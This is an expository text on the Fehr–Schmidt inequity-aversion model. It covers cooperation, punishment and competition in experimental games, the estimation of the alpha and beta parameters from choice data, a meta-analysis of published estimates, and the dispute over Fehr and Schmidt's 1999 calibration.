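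Nobody contributes in equilibrium if more than *m*(*n* − 1)/2 players have *m* + β below 1. With four players and *m* = 0.5, this limit is 0.75, so one such player is enough to prevent contributions. With ten players and the same *m*, the limit is 2.25, so it takes three. With fewer free riders, the rest can cooperate among themselves, provided their α is not too large.

In the two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperating is an equilibrium only if *m* + β is above 1 for both. Otherwise both defect, contributing nothing. If instead one player moves first and the other sees the choice, a second mover with *m* + β above 1 will match that choice, so even a selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate. In experiments by Hayashi, Yamagishi and others, first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously, and second movers often cooperated in return.

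### What players expect of each other

Even when everyone in a group is willing to cooperate, it is still an equilibrium for no one to contribute, because a lone contributor loses money and ends up behind the others. What players expect of each other can therefore matter as much as how fair-minded they are. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses the prisoner's dilemma when players don't know each other's preferences.

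Most of Hashidate's paper uses an altruistic utility function, in which each player adds some fraction of the other's payoff to their own. An appendix repeats the analysis with the Fehr–Schmidt function. Let *q* be the probability that a player assigns to the other cooperating. The player should cooperate if

*q*β − (1 − *q*)α ≥ (*q* × temptation + (1 − *q*) × loss) / gap,

where the temptation is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, the loss is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, and the gap is the difference between their payoffs when only one defects. So β counts only to the extent that the player expects cooperation, and α only to the extent that the player expects defection.

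In one of Hashidate's games, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 2. A player with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 cooperates only if they think the other is at least 74% likely to cooperate. With α = 4 and the same β, the threshold rises to 93%. If both players have α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

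Hashidate shows that this can happen even when players differ and have an accurate picture of the population. In the altruistic version of the same game, each player gives the other's payoff a weight between 1/3 and 1 relative to their own, with every value in that range equally likely. If everyone expects cooperation, everyone cooperates, and if everyone expects defection, everyone defects. But universal defection lasts only if everybody is certain of it. With an expected cooperation rate of *q*, the share who want to cooperate is 3*q*/(2 + *q*), which is larger than *q* whenever *q* is between 0 and 1. If people expected 10% to cooperate, 14% would, and if they then expected 14%, 20% would.

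The numerical example for inequity-averse players is weaker. Hashidate finds three equilibria, with cooperation rates of 0%, 39% and 86%, but draws β from 0 to 3, although the model requires it to be below 1. If β is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, universal defection is the only equilibrium. Cooperation and defection are both equilibria again if everyone has a β of at least 0.25, so the general point holds, but only in populations where nearly everybody minds being ahead.

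Changing the payoffs can also remove the second equilibrium. When the temptation is larger than the loss, expecting others to cooperate makes defecting more attractive, and the altruistic model has a single equilibrium. In one example, 57% of players cooperate at that equilibrium.

Hashidate adds a parameter for how much players trust their own estimate of other people. A player with doubts acts on a more pessimistic estimate. If the players are inequity-averse, this means assuming that the other player minds being ahead less and being behind more. In an example with altruistic players, a player starts out 64% sure that the other is generous enough for cooperation to be the more likely choice. Moderate doubt lowers this to 36% and strong doubt to 1%. Hashidate predicts that if two people are equally generous and have the same estimate of others, the more confident one will cooperate more.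 No experiment has tested this yet, and the analysis of confidence relies on what Hashidate describes as an approximation.

Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which mutual defection paid 2, a lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator got 1. As the payoff from mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%. The Fehr–Schmidt function and altruism both predict this direction. Under Fehr–Schmidt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate needs a β of at least 0.67 to cooperate when the payoff is 3, but only 0.17 when it is 6.

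### Punishment

In the public goods game without punishment, a strong dislike of earning less than others makes cooperation harder, because contributors can catch up with a free rider only by no longer contributing. Punishment gives them another way to reduce the difference in payoffs.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, reducing another player's payoff by 1 cost a player roughly 0.2. In the earlier group of four with *m* = 0.4, three contributors end with 12 each and a lone free rider with 22. Suppose just one of the contributors is inequity-averse and the other players are selfish.

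Each unit of punishment costs this player 0.2 and narrows the gap to the free rider by 0.8. It also puts the player 0.2 further behind each of the two contributors who don't punish. The total shortfall therefore falls by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the average shortfall across the three other players falls by 0.133. Punishing is worthwhile if 0.133α is at least 0.2, so α must be at least 1.5.

For example, a player with α = 2 spends 2.5 to take 12.5 from the free rider, which leaves both with 9.5. Punishing gives this player a utility of 9.5 − 2 × 5/3 = 6.17, while doing nothing gives 12 − 2 × 10/3 = 5.33. A player with α = 1 would get 7.83 from punishing and 8.67 from doing nothing, so that player's threat to punish would not be credible.

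The free rider ends up with 9.5 instead of the 16 that each player gets when all four contribute. A selfish player who expects punishment therefore contributes, and nobody has to be punished. The punisher must also be willing to contribute when the others do, which requires β of at least 0.6. One player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 is thus enough to make three selfish players cooperate fully.

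The conditions are easier to meet when several people punish, since they share the cost and fall less far behind the others. With β = 0.6, two punishers each need an α of about 0.8. Three each need only 0.45, which anyone with β = 0.6 exceeds because Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β. A single punisher finds the conditions harder to meet in a larger group, because they fall behind more bystanders. When all the others are selfish, the cost per unit of punishment must be below 1/(*n* − 1), however large the punisher's α. That limit is a third with four players and a ninth with ten.

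This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the same threat can support any common level of contributions, including zero. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it gives everyone the same payoff and the highest total. In the experiment, roughly 80% of players contributed everything, which is consistent with that. The argument also requires the selfish players to believe that a punisher is present.

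### Competing proposers and responders

Suppose two proposers compete for one responder, and the rival has offered 0.8. A proposer who loses gets nothing, and is 0.8 behind the responder and 0.2 behind the rival. These gaps add up to 1 whatever the rival offers, so the utility of losing is always −α/2. A proposer who offers 0.81 instead wins and keeps 0.19, which is 0.62 less than the responder gets and 0.19 more than the rival gets. The utility of winning is then 0.19 − 0.31α − 0.095β.

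For a selfish proposer, outbidding raises the score from 0 to 0.19. For a proposer with α = 4 and β = 0.6, it raises the score from −2 to −1.11. The inequity-averse proposer gains more because winning removes the rival's lead and shrinks the responder's lead. Each proposer therefore keeps outbidding the other until the responder gets everything. Fehr and Schmidt proved that this is the only equilibrium outcome for any α and β they allow, whether or not the players know each other's parameters.

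Competition between responders works through their beliefs about each other. A responder who expects another to accept a low offer cannot bring about equality by refusing, and would end up with nothing, behind both the proposer and the responder who accepted. In an example from Fehr and Charness, two responders who would each refuse anything under 40% in an ordinary ultimatum game both accept 3% if each expects the other to.

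If a responder expects all the others to refuse, one more refusal leaves everyone equal at zero. Low offers can then fail, but only if every responder is willing to refuse them. The highest offer they can hold out for depends on the least averse of them:

α / ((1 − β)(*n* − 1) + 2α + β),

where *n* includes the proposer. For α = 1 and β = 0.6, this is 0.33 with one responder, 0.29 with two and 0.22 with five. If a single responder has α = 0, it is zero, and the proposer can keep everything.

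Generous proposers are also rarer in this game. Giving a unit to one responder reduces the proposer's lead over that person by 2 but over each of the others by only 1. A proposer offers half voluntarily only if β is above 2/3 with two responders or 5/6 with five, compared with 1/2 in the ultimatum game.

Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008; journal version 2009), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, tested this account with 238 students in Zurich. Each session used one of four games: the ordinary ultimatum game, or a version with two responders, five responders or two proposers. Participants divided 100 units with randomly chosen partners in each of 20 rounds. The table gives the average accepted offer in the last round.

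| Game | Average accepted offer (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Two proposers, one responder | 77.8 |
| One proposer, one responder | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 13.8 |

Adding a second responder more than halved the offer. The Fehr–Schmidt function, with the mix of types assumed in 1999, predicted offers of 43.4 in the ordinary game and 17.0 with two responders. Pure self-interest cannot explain the drop, because selfish responders would already accept next to nothing in the ordinary game.

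Part of the drop would occur even if competition didn't change responders' behaviour, because an offer fails only if every responder refuses it. If half of all responders accept anything and half insist on 30, an offer of 20 fails half the time with one responder, a quarter of the time with two and about 3% of the time with five. But responders also became more willing to accept low offers. All of them refused offers below 10 in the ordinary game, while between 50% and 78% did so with competition. After allowing for the size of the offer, a responder was about 27 percentage points less likely to refuse with one competitor and 53 points less likely with four.

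To find out why, Fischbacher and colleagues asked responders in each round whether they thought the others would accept. These beliefs were the main factor behind the change in refusals between games. The result also counts against the rival explanation that responders are selfish and refuse low offers by mistake. Refusals became rarer with competition, whereas mistaken refusals should have become more common, because accepting brings only a chance of the money and a mistaken refusal therefore loses less money on average. However, the experimenters recorded beliefs without manipulating them, so some responders may have decided to accept first and then assumed that others would too.

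The formula did worse with two proposers. It predicts that the responder gets at least 98 units, but the average was 77.8, and in the last ten rounds 61% of offers were between 60 and 80. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the difference to errors. If a rival sometimes bids too low, or a responder sometimes takes the lower offer, bidding nearly everything is no longer the best reply. When they added random errors to the Fehr–Schmidt function, making mistakes less likely the more they reduced utility, its predictions came close to the average accepted offer in all four games. An agent that always picks the option with the highest score would not reproduce this effect.

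### Who sets the outcome

In these games, the outcome depends less on how many players are fair-minded than on what a single player can do about an unequal result. One selfish player can end cooperation if the others can respond only by contributing less, whereas one inequity-averse player can enforce it if punishment is available. In the two market games, a fair-minded competitor cannot prevent an unequal result and so behaves selfishly.

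Fehr and Schmidt show how much this matters with a small change to the market with competing proposers. The responder may take any offer, but the chosen proposer may then withdraw it, which leaves everyone with nothing. Selfish or altruistic proposers would never withdraw, so the new rule makes no difference to them. But suppose there are two proposers, and one with α = 2 and β = 0.6 wins with an offer of 0.8. Going through with it gives this proposer a utility of 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.06 = −0.46, while withdrawing gives 0, so the proposer withdraws. The same player would not withdraw an equal split. A responder who knows this may prefer an offer of half to a higher one, and the proposers have less reason to outbid each other.

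In some gift exchange experiments, workers compete for a job and the one who gets it then chooses how hard to work. A worker whose payoff is below the firm's chooses the minimum effort. If the wage puts the worker ahead, a worker with a large enough β works harder to reduce the lead. A wage cut can therefore lose the firm more through reduced effort than it saves in pay, even when others would take the job for less. In the experiment by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger, firms offered wages well above the selfish prediction and did not lower them over time, whereas offers kept falling in the comparable market where responders could only accept or refuse.

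## Estimating the parameters from people's choices

Predictions like these depend on how many people have a β above 0.5 or an α above 1.5, so a modeller needs to know how both parameters are distributed among real people. Fehr and Schmidt calibrated the parameters, meaning they chose values that reproduce known results without a formal statistical fit. To match earlier ultimatum experiments, they gave 30% of people an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. They set β to 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β, and the 10% of people with an α of 4 account for almost half of the average α. Structural estimation instead uses a statistical method to fit the parameters to observed choices.

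### Which choices reveal α and β

Suppose a player who is ahead can pay *p* dollars to raise the other player's payoff by $1. Paying changes the player's score by β(1 + *p*) − *p*, so anyone who pays has a β of at least *p*/(1 + *p*). Someone who will pay 25 cents but not $1 has a β between 0.2 and 0.5, and offering prices in between would narrow the range.

The same reasoning applies when a player pays to lower the other player's payoff, and when a player who has less than the other makes a trade. The table shows what each trade reveals when the price is 25 cents.

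| Position | Trade the person accepts | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | pay 25 cents to give the other $1 | β is at least 0.2 |
| Ahead | pay 25 cents to take $1 from the other | β is at most −0.33 |
| Behind | pay 25 cents to take $1 from the other | α is at least 0.33 |
| Behind | pay 25 cents to give the other $1 | α is at most −0.2 |

A selfish person and someone with α = β = 0.1 both turn down all four trades, so only prices close to zero can distinguish them. Fehr and Charness defend the use of such cheap trades by arguing that they are common in daily life, as when someone gives a stranger directions.

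The ordinary dictator game provides little information about either parameter. A gift shows only that β is at least 0.5, and α has no effect because dictators who give no more than half never end up behind. Increasing the sum would reveal nothing more. Fehr and Charness therefore call for a large set of dictator-style choices at different prices, including some in which the decider has less than the other person.

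Refusals in the ultimatum game reveal α. If the lowest share that someone accepts is *s*, the threshold formula gives α = *s*/(1 − 2*s*), so a threshold of 40% means an α of 2. Near one half, small differences in the threshold change α a lot, with 45% giving 4.5 and 48% giving 12. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, who used ultimatum and dictator games, could not have found an α above 4.5. A responder may also refuse out of anger at the proposer, and the estimate of α then includes that anger as well as dislike of being behind.

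Ultimatum offers are harder to interpret because they depend on what the proposer expects. Suppose two proposers each have 100 to divide and can offer either 30 or 45. The first is selfish and thinks that 40% of responders would accept 30 and 95% would accept 45. The expected payoffs are 28 and 52, so this proposer offers 45. The second has β = 0.6 and thinks that everybody accepts everything. The utilities are 46 and 49, so this proposer also offers 45. Nobody could tell from the offers alone that the first proposer fears refusal and the second dislikes being ahead. Many studies deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that every proposer knows how often responders actually refuse each offer. If proposers don't know this, the estimate of β will be wrong.

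### Choice lists

*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) avoids the problem of beliefs by letting only one person act. In the Equality Equivalence Test, this person chooses repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one. When Kerschbamer ran the test, the equal split was always €10 each. In one list of five choices, the unequal option gave the other person €13 and the chooser €8, €9, €10, €11 or €12. A second list was the same except that the other person got €7.

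The chooser's own payoff rises down each list, so a consistent person switches from the equal to the unequal option at most once. Calculating the Fehr–Schmidt utility of both options at each switching point gives a range for each parameter.

| Lowest own payoff at which the person takes the unequal option | α, from the list where the other gets €13 | β, from the list where the other gets €7 |
|---|---|---|
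| €8 | −0.4 or less | −2 or less |
| €9 | −0.4 to −0.25 | −2 to −0.5 |
| €10 | −0.25 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 |
| €11 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| €12 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| never | 2 or more | 0.4 or more |

The test can sort people into types without the Fehr–Schmidt function. It assumes only that people have consistent preferences, want more money for themselves, and prefer a larger equal split to a smaller one, and that any change in their attitude to the other person's payoff happens where the two payoffs are equal. Researchers need the function when they want to estimate parameters that other studies can use.

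In Kerschbamer's test in Innsbruck, 96 students made the choices. Four switched back and forth and were excluded from the analysis. Of the remaining 92, 87 cared at least as much about the other person's payoff when ahead as when behind. Some form of altruism fitted the choices of 61 people, and some form of inequality aversion fitted those of 22. But 45 of the 92 also made the choices a selfish person would make, and when Fehr and Charness classified these people separately, only 12% of the sample remained inequity-averse.

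The test can label an inequity-averse person as selfish. Someone with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, for example, switches at €11 in both lists, as a selfish person might. Smaller steps between the choices, or a larger gap between the two payoffs, would separate them, so the share of each type depends partly on the amounts the experimenter picks, as Kerschbamer acknowledges. The test is short enough to add to another experiment, and a later study that gave it to the same people a week apart suggests that most of them keep their type.

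### Budget lines

A researcher can offer a line of possible divisions instead of two options. Andreoni and Miller did this with their tokens, whose values to the two players set the price of giving. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) used the same approach to fit a CES function to each person separately.

Several lines are necessary because the CES function has two parameters, the share parameter *a* and the curvature *c*. If giving the other player $1 costs *p*, the person divides the money so that

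own / other = (*p* × *a*/(1 − *a*))^(1/(1 − *c*)).

Suppose that at a price of $1 somebody keeps twice as much as they give. This fits both *a* = 0.67 with *c* = 0 and *a* = 0.8 with *c* = −1. If the price rises to $4, a person with the first pair of values keeps eight times as much as they give, while a person with the second pair keeps only four times as much. Observing choices at a second price therefore makes it possible to distinguish the selfish motive from the concern for an even split.

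On such lines the other player can gain only if the chooser loses. People's choices there show how much they will give up to help, but not whether they will pay to hurt. Measuring a positive α also requires lines on which both payoffs rise together, so that holding the other player back costs the chooser money. Andreoni and Miller used lines of this second kind in a session with 34 students, some of whom held down the value of the tokens.

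### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice, and no fixed values of α and β can explain that. Structural estimation deals with it by adding a random error to each option's score. If the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal one), the probability of choosing A over B is

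P(A) = exp(*U*_A/λ) / (exp(*U*_A/λ) + exp(*U*_B/λ)).

Here λ measures noise. This is the logit formula, and with more than two options the denominator has one term for each.

A person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 who chooses between (5, 5) and (7, 2) assigns them utilities of 5 and 4. With λ = 1, the probability of choosing the equal split is exp(5)/(exp(5) + exp(4)) = 148.4/(148.4 + 54.6), or 73%. It rises to 88% with λ = 0.5 and falls to 55%, close to chance, with λ = 5. If β were 0.2 instead, (7, 2) would have a utility of 6, and at λ = 1 the person would choose the equal split only 27% of the time, so choosing it is evidence for the higher β. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and searches for the values of α, β and λ that make the product largest.

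Repeating one choice does not separate β from the noise parameter λ. If a person takes (5, 5) over (7, 2) in seven cases out of ten, then 5β − 2 = 0.85λ, which holds for β = 0.57 with λ = 1 and for β = 0.42 with λ = 0.1. Also offering (5, 5) against (6, 2) separates them, because a person with the first pair of values would take the equal split 78% of the time, while a person with the second would take it almost always.

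Kerschbamer recommends this kind of estimation as a complement to the lists. It can include people who switch back and forth, and it yields standard errors, which show whether a person's departure from selfishness could be chance. Researchers also use the logit formula to estimate α and β for language models. A published λ needs rescaling if the simulated agent's payoffs are in different units. For example, a λ fitted to payoffs in euros leaves almost no randomness in the agent's choices when its payoffs are in cents.

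### One estimate for everyone, for a few types or for each person

Researchers can fit the parameters at three levels. In an aggregate estimate, they pool everyone's choices and fit a single α and β, as if one person had made them all. In a finite-mixture estimate, they assume that the population contains a few types and estimate each type's parameters and share of the population. In an individual estimate, they fit α and β to each person separately, then report the mean or median.

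*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) found three types among students, none of them purely selfish. Using Fehr and Schmidt's sign convention, one of its sets of estimates has an α of −0.159 for 40.5% of people, −0.065 for 47.4% and 0.437 for 12.1%. The average, −0.042, is close to indifference to being behind, even though nearly nine people in ten would give up a little to help somebody richer and the rest would pay to reduce that person's payoff.

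Estimating the parameters separately for each person preserves all the differences between people, but each estimate rests on few choices and picks up that person's mistakes. When Bruhin and colleagues predicted choices they had not used to fit the parameters, the individual estimates did only slightly better than the three types. A simulated population with three kinds of agent may therefore be nearly as good as one with several hundred.

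### The Dutch population and its beliefs

Researchers can avoid the difficulty with ultimatum offers by asking proposers what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did so with a representative internet panel in the Netherlands. Their analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game over 1,000 points, worth €10. Proposers chose from eight offers: 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000. The researchers left out the even split so that every proposer had to offer either more or less than half. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each offer. After making their own offers, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer, though some were asked instead how many would refuse.

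The utility function extends Fehr and Schmidt's with squared terms, so that the penalties may curve:

*U* = own payoff − α₁ × shortfall − α₂ × shortfall² − β₁ × lead − β₂ × lead².

In the model, a proposer multiplies the score of each division by the chance they think it will be accepted, and logistic errors allow for mistakes. Beliefs and preferences can be correlated, because a person who cares little about being behind may also expect others not to care. Bellemare and colleagues found that people who were more optimistic about acceptance were less averse to being behind. They also had to correct for question wording, because proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about refusal.

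Proposers' beliefs about which offers would be accepted were far from accurate. Responders accepted 32% of offers of 300 and 93% of offers of 450, but by the model's estimates, proposers expected very roughly 42% and 54%. At the true rates, a selfish proposer would expect 224 points from offering 300 and 512 from offering 450, so fear of refusal alone would explain a nearly equal offer. At the believed rates, the two offers are worth about the same to a selfish proposer, so the many fair offers need another explanation, such as a dislike of being ahead.

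To see which reading was right, Bellemare and colleagues used their estimates to predict the choices of other panel members in a dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse. The version that assumed rational expectations predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give 450. The version that used stated beliefs predicted 7% and 44%, close to the actual 7% and 51%. This is strong evidence for asking people about their beliefs, because the dictators' choices were not used in the estimation.

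The penalty for being behind grew with the gap but, unexpectedly, each additional point added less to it than the one before. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = −0.3 and payoffs in thousands of points, for example, a shortfall of 400 points lowers utility by the equivalent of 352 points, and a shortfall of 1,000 lowers it by 700. Fehr and Schmidt's calibrated average matched the estimates for small gaps but was too high for large ones. The penalty for being ahead was nearly linear, which does not support the idea that dictators stop partway because the penalty steepens. The penalty for being behind curved when the model used people's stated beliefs, but not when it assumed rational expectations.

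Of the responders, 43% refused offers that were too high as well as offers that were too low. Only 55% would accept all 1,000 points. In the linear formula, refusing the entire sum requires a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt's rules exclude. Dislike of being ahead may not fully explain these refusals. In video experiments by Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, people who refused generous offers also mentioned losing face, or thought such an offer unlikely. In the Dutch game, only about 1% of proposers offered everything, so responders who chose to refuse such an offer were unlikely to lose money by it.

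Age made the largest difference to these answers. Among people under 35, 87% would accept the whole sum, compared with 31% of those over 54. With other characteristics equal, the estimated β₁ was about three times as high for the older group as for the younger one. It was lower for educated people and those with high incomes. The estimated α hardly varied, except that it was higher for retired people. Young, highly educated people who were not in paid work, the group most like a typical student sample, were the closest to selfish. Their average aversion to being ahead was very close to Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, which rests mostly on students.

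### Averaging the published estimates

In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, the plain averages are 0.33 for α and 0.25 for β. These averages give noisy and precise estimates equal weight, and 21 of the α values come from a single article. Nunnari and Pozzi therefore used a model that gives precise estimates more weight and accounts for similarity among estimates from the same study. The model's estimate of the mean α is 0.47, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.64. Its estimate of the mean β is 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.40.

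The estimates vary widely around these averages, and roughly 40% of the α estimates are zero or negative. Almost none of the variation in α comes from small sample sizes. About 58% is between studies and 42% is between estimates within the same study, so adding more subjects to each experiment would not make the results agree.

Estimates of α (aversion to being behind) and β (aversion to being ahead) differ partly because of the task. In strategic games, where the other player also acts, the estimated mean α is 0.83, compared with 0.24 when a single person decides. The mean β is 0.23 in games and 0.37 in individual choices. Refusing a low offer probably reflects both dislike of being behind and a wish to punish, which raises α in games. Players may also see one another as opponents. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people mind being ahead more when the outcome is entirely their own doing. A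 modeller should therefore take both parameters from the kind of task the agent will face, and avoid combining a high α from games with a high β from individual choices.

Selective publication may also have raised the estimates of α. Very imprecise negative estimates of α are missing from the literature, and slightly more results than expected fall just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for selective publication lowers the mean α to 0.34 and raises the mean β to 0.40. Nunnari and Pozzi do not find the evidence of bias compelling, since some experiments cannot produce negative values. Even without the correction, they cannot show that α is larger than β on average, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed for every individual.

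Across the 140 pairs of estimates, the correlation between α and β is 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Most of these pairs describe groups, so the correlation doesn't show whether the same individuals dislike both kinds of inequality. Several experiments that estimated the parameters for individuals also found no link, but Bellemare and colleagues found a modest positive correlation of about 0.25.

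The link between α and β affects how many groups in a simulated population contain someone who can enforce cooperation. In the public goods game with punishment, one player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 could make three selfish players cooperate. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 10% of people meet the condition on α and 40% meet the condition on β. If everyone who meets the condition on α also meets the condition on β, a group of four has a 34% chance of containing at least one such player. If the two parameters are independent, the chance is 15%.

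Papers cite different versions of the meta-analysis. An early version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), found means of 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β from 85 estimates in 26 articles. The December 2022 version has the 289 estimates described here. The largest version, which Fehr and Charness cite in their 2024 review, has 297 estimates from 41 articles, with means of 0.53 for α and 0.33 for β. In that version, α is 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in strategic games. The mean α has risen with each version, while the mean β has changed little.

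An agent with the average parameter values would not behave like an average person. Its β of 0.33 is below 0.5, so it gives nothing in an ordinary dictator game, whereas most real dictators give something. It would give only if each dollar the other player received cost it less than about 50 cents. To reproduce the average gift, a simulation needs some agents with a β well above the mean.

### How many people are inequity-averse

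Fehr and Charness collected the results of the Equality Equivalence Test from five student samples and four samples of the general public.

| Sample | Inequity-averse | Altruistic | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples (Austria, Germany, Poland; 92 to 280 people each) | 7–12% | 28–50% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Denmark, 885 people | 23% | 47% | 9% | 20% |
| United States, 1,000 people | 42% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
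| Germany, first wave, 2,794 people | 65% | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany, second wave, 2,583 people | 68% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

Every public sample has a larger share of inequity-averse people and a smaller share of selfish people than any student sample. The size of the difference is much less certain. The two German rows come from the same panel two years apart, and the share of inequity-averse people in Denmark is a third of the share in Germany. Altruists are about half as common in the public samples, on average, as among students, but in Denmark they are as common as in the student samples with the most altruists.

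However, the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference between students and other people in either parameter. But few of its studies included non-students, and only four drew representative samples. It also combines estimates from very different tasks, and the task affects α more than any plausible difference between populations. The tests in the table are better evidence because they compare populations using the same kind of task. Studies with budget lines gave similar results. Fisman and others found that the general population gives more weight to the other person and to equality than students do, even after allowing for age. Differences in income do not seem to be the cause, since income has no visible effect on estimates of α and β.

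The test sorts people into categories that the researcher has fixed beforehand, whereas three surveys in Denmark and Switzerland derived the categories from the data. Participants chose from many budget lines. On some, helping another person cost them money, and on others, hurting did. A clustering algorithm then grouped people who made similar choices. It determined the number of groups itself, adding one only when this described the choices better by more than a set amount.

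All three surveys produced the same three groups. In Denmark, where Epper and others surveyed 3,691 people, 37% were inequity-averse, 30% altruistic and 33% predominantly selfish. In Switzerland, the figures were 51%, 34% and 15% among 816 people in 2017, and 46%, 31% and 24% among 916 people in 2020. Envious or spiteful people were too few and too unlike one another to form a group, so the algorithm placed them with the selfish or the inequity-averse.

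In Denmark, the Equality Equivalence Test found 23% of people to be inequity-averse and 47% altruistic, while the clustering study found 37% and 30%. The samples were different, but both were broad and came from the same country, so much of the gap probably comes from the method. Estimates of the share of inequity-averse people are therefore only accurate to within ten or fifteen percentage points, even for a single population.

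The evidence that the three groups exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact sizes. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, found the groups in four separate data sets and report that they are very stable over time. A model with the three types predicted new choices as well as a model with separate parameters for every person, substantially better than a model of a single average person, and better than a modern machine-learning algorithm.

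## Testing whether one set of parameters explains several games

Estimates of α and β vary with the task, but the theory gives each person one fixed pair of values. Someone building a simulated agent needs to know whether values taken from one game predict behaviour in another. Fehr and Schmidt made a first attempt to test this in 1999, but they could not follow individuals from one game to another because different people had played each game. They asked instead whether a population that behaves like real people in the ultimatum game would also do so in other games.

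### How the 1999 values follow from ultimatum data

Fehr and Schmidt began with responders. They assumed that 10% of people have an acceptance threshold of 4/9, because some people in every ultimatum experiment refuse offers very close to half. They set the threshold at 1/3 for 30% of people and 1/4 for another 30%, and assumed that the remaining 30% accept any offer. Under the threshold formula, these correspond to α values of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.

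A proposer who knows these shares can work out what each offer is worth. A selfish proposer only needs to consider offers at a threshold, because offering slightly more than a threshold does not lead any more responders to accept.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost nothing | 30% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
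| 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A selfish proposer therefore offers a third. A proposer who dislikes being ahead also loses β times the lead whenever the responder accepts. The lead is 1/3 after an offer of 1/3 and 1/9 after an offer of 4/9, so the expected utilities are

- 0.9 × (2/3 − β/3) = 0.6 − 0.3β for an offer of 1/3
- 5/9 − β/9 = 0.556 − 0.111β for an offer of 4/9.

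The two are equal at β = 0.235. Above that value the proposer offers 4/9, and above 0.5 the proposer offers half.

Among real proposers, roughly 40% offer half, 30% offer between 40% and 50%, and 30% offer less than 40%. Matching these groups to the cut-offs gives 40% of people a β above 0.5, 30% a β between 0.235 and 0.5, and 30% a β below 0.235. Fehr and Schmidt then chose 0.6, 0.25 and 0 to represent the three intervals.

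The β values in this calibration are less reliable than the α values. They depend on proposers knowing how responders will react, and the Dutch proposers whom Bellemare and colleagues questioned did not know. Small changes in the α shares also move the cut-offs. In one later sample, so many responders demanded nearly half that even a selfish proposer would have done best to offer half, so β could not be inferred from offers.

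### Carrying the same population into the other games

In a typical public goods game, with four players and *m* = 0.5, a single player with β below 0.5 is enough to stop everyone from contributing. The chance that four randomly chosen people all have β above 0.5 is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, so the calibrated population should contribute almost nothing. In the final rounds of experiments, 73% of players contributed nothing. Fehr and Schmidt thought this prediction fit most individual choices, and suggested that random mistakes might explain much of the rest. But a population of purely selfish people would also contribute nothing, so this game gives no reason to prefer their theory.

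When five responders compete, one with α = 0 is enough to drive the offer to zero. The chance that a group includes such a responder is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Fehr and Schmidt compare this with the 71% of responders who were willing to accept zero in the experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere. The comparison is loose, since 83% is a share of groups and 71% is a share of people. Accepting zero is also an equilibrium in the other 17% of groups, so the theory is compatible with any figure from 83% to 100%.

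Punishment gives the most interesting prediction, because selfish players would never punish. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a group of four can sustain cooperation if it includes one person with α = 4 or two people with α = 1, as long as they also have β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everybody with an α of 1 or 4 does. A group then fails only if nobody has α = 4 and at most one person has α = 1:

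0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.389.

The other 61.1% of groups can sustain cooperation. In the experiment, roughly 80% of players contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt called the model "roughly consistent" with this result and warned that cooperation in the experiment might have been unusually high.

Competing proposers provide no test of the calibration, since the theory predicts the same outcome for every permitted α and β.

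### The dispute over the calibration

Avner Shaked, an economist at the University of Bonn, objected to nearly every step of this exercise. In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), a pamphlet emailed to more than 300 game theorists, he accused Fehr and Schmidt of presenting a rough calculation as a successful test. A longer critique followed in 2006. The dispute reached a journal in 2010, when Binmore and Shaked used the theory in *Experimental Economics* as a case study of claims that the data do not support.

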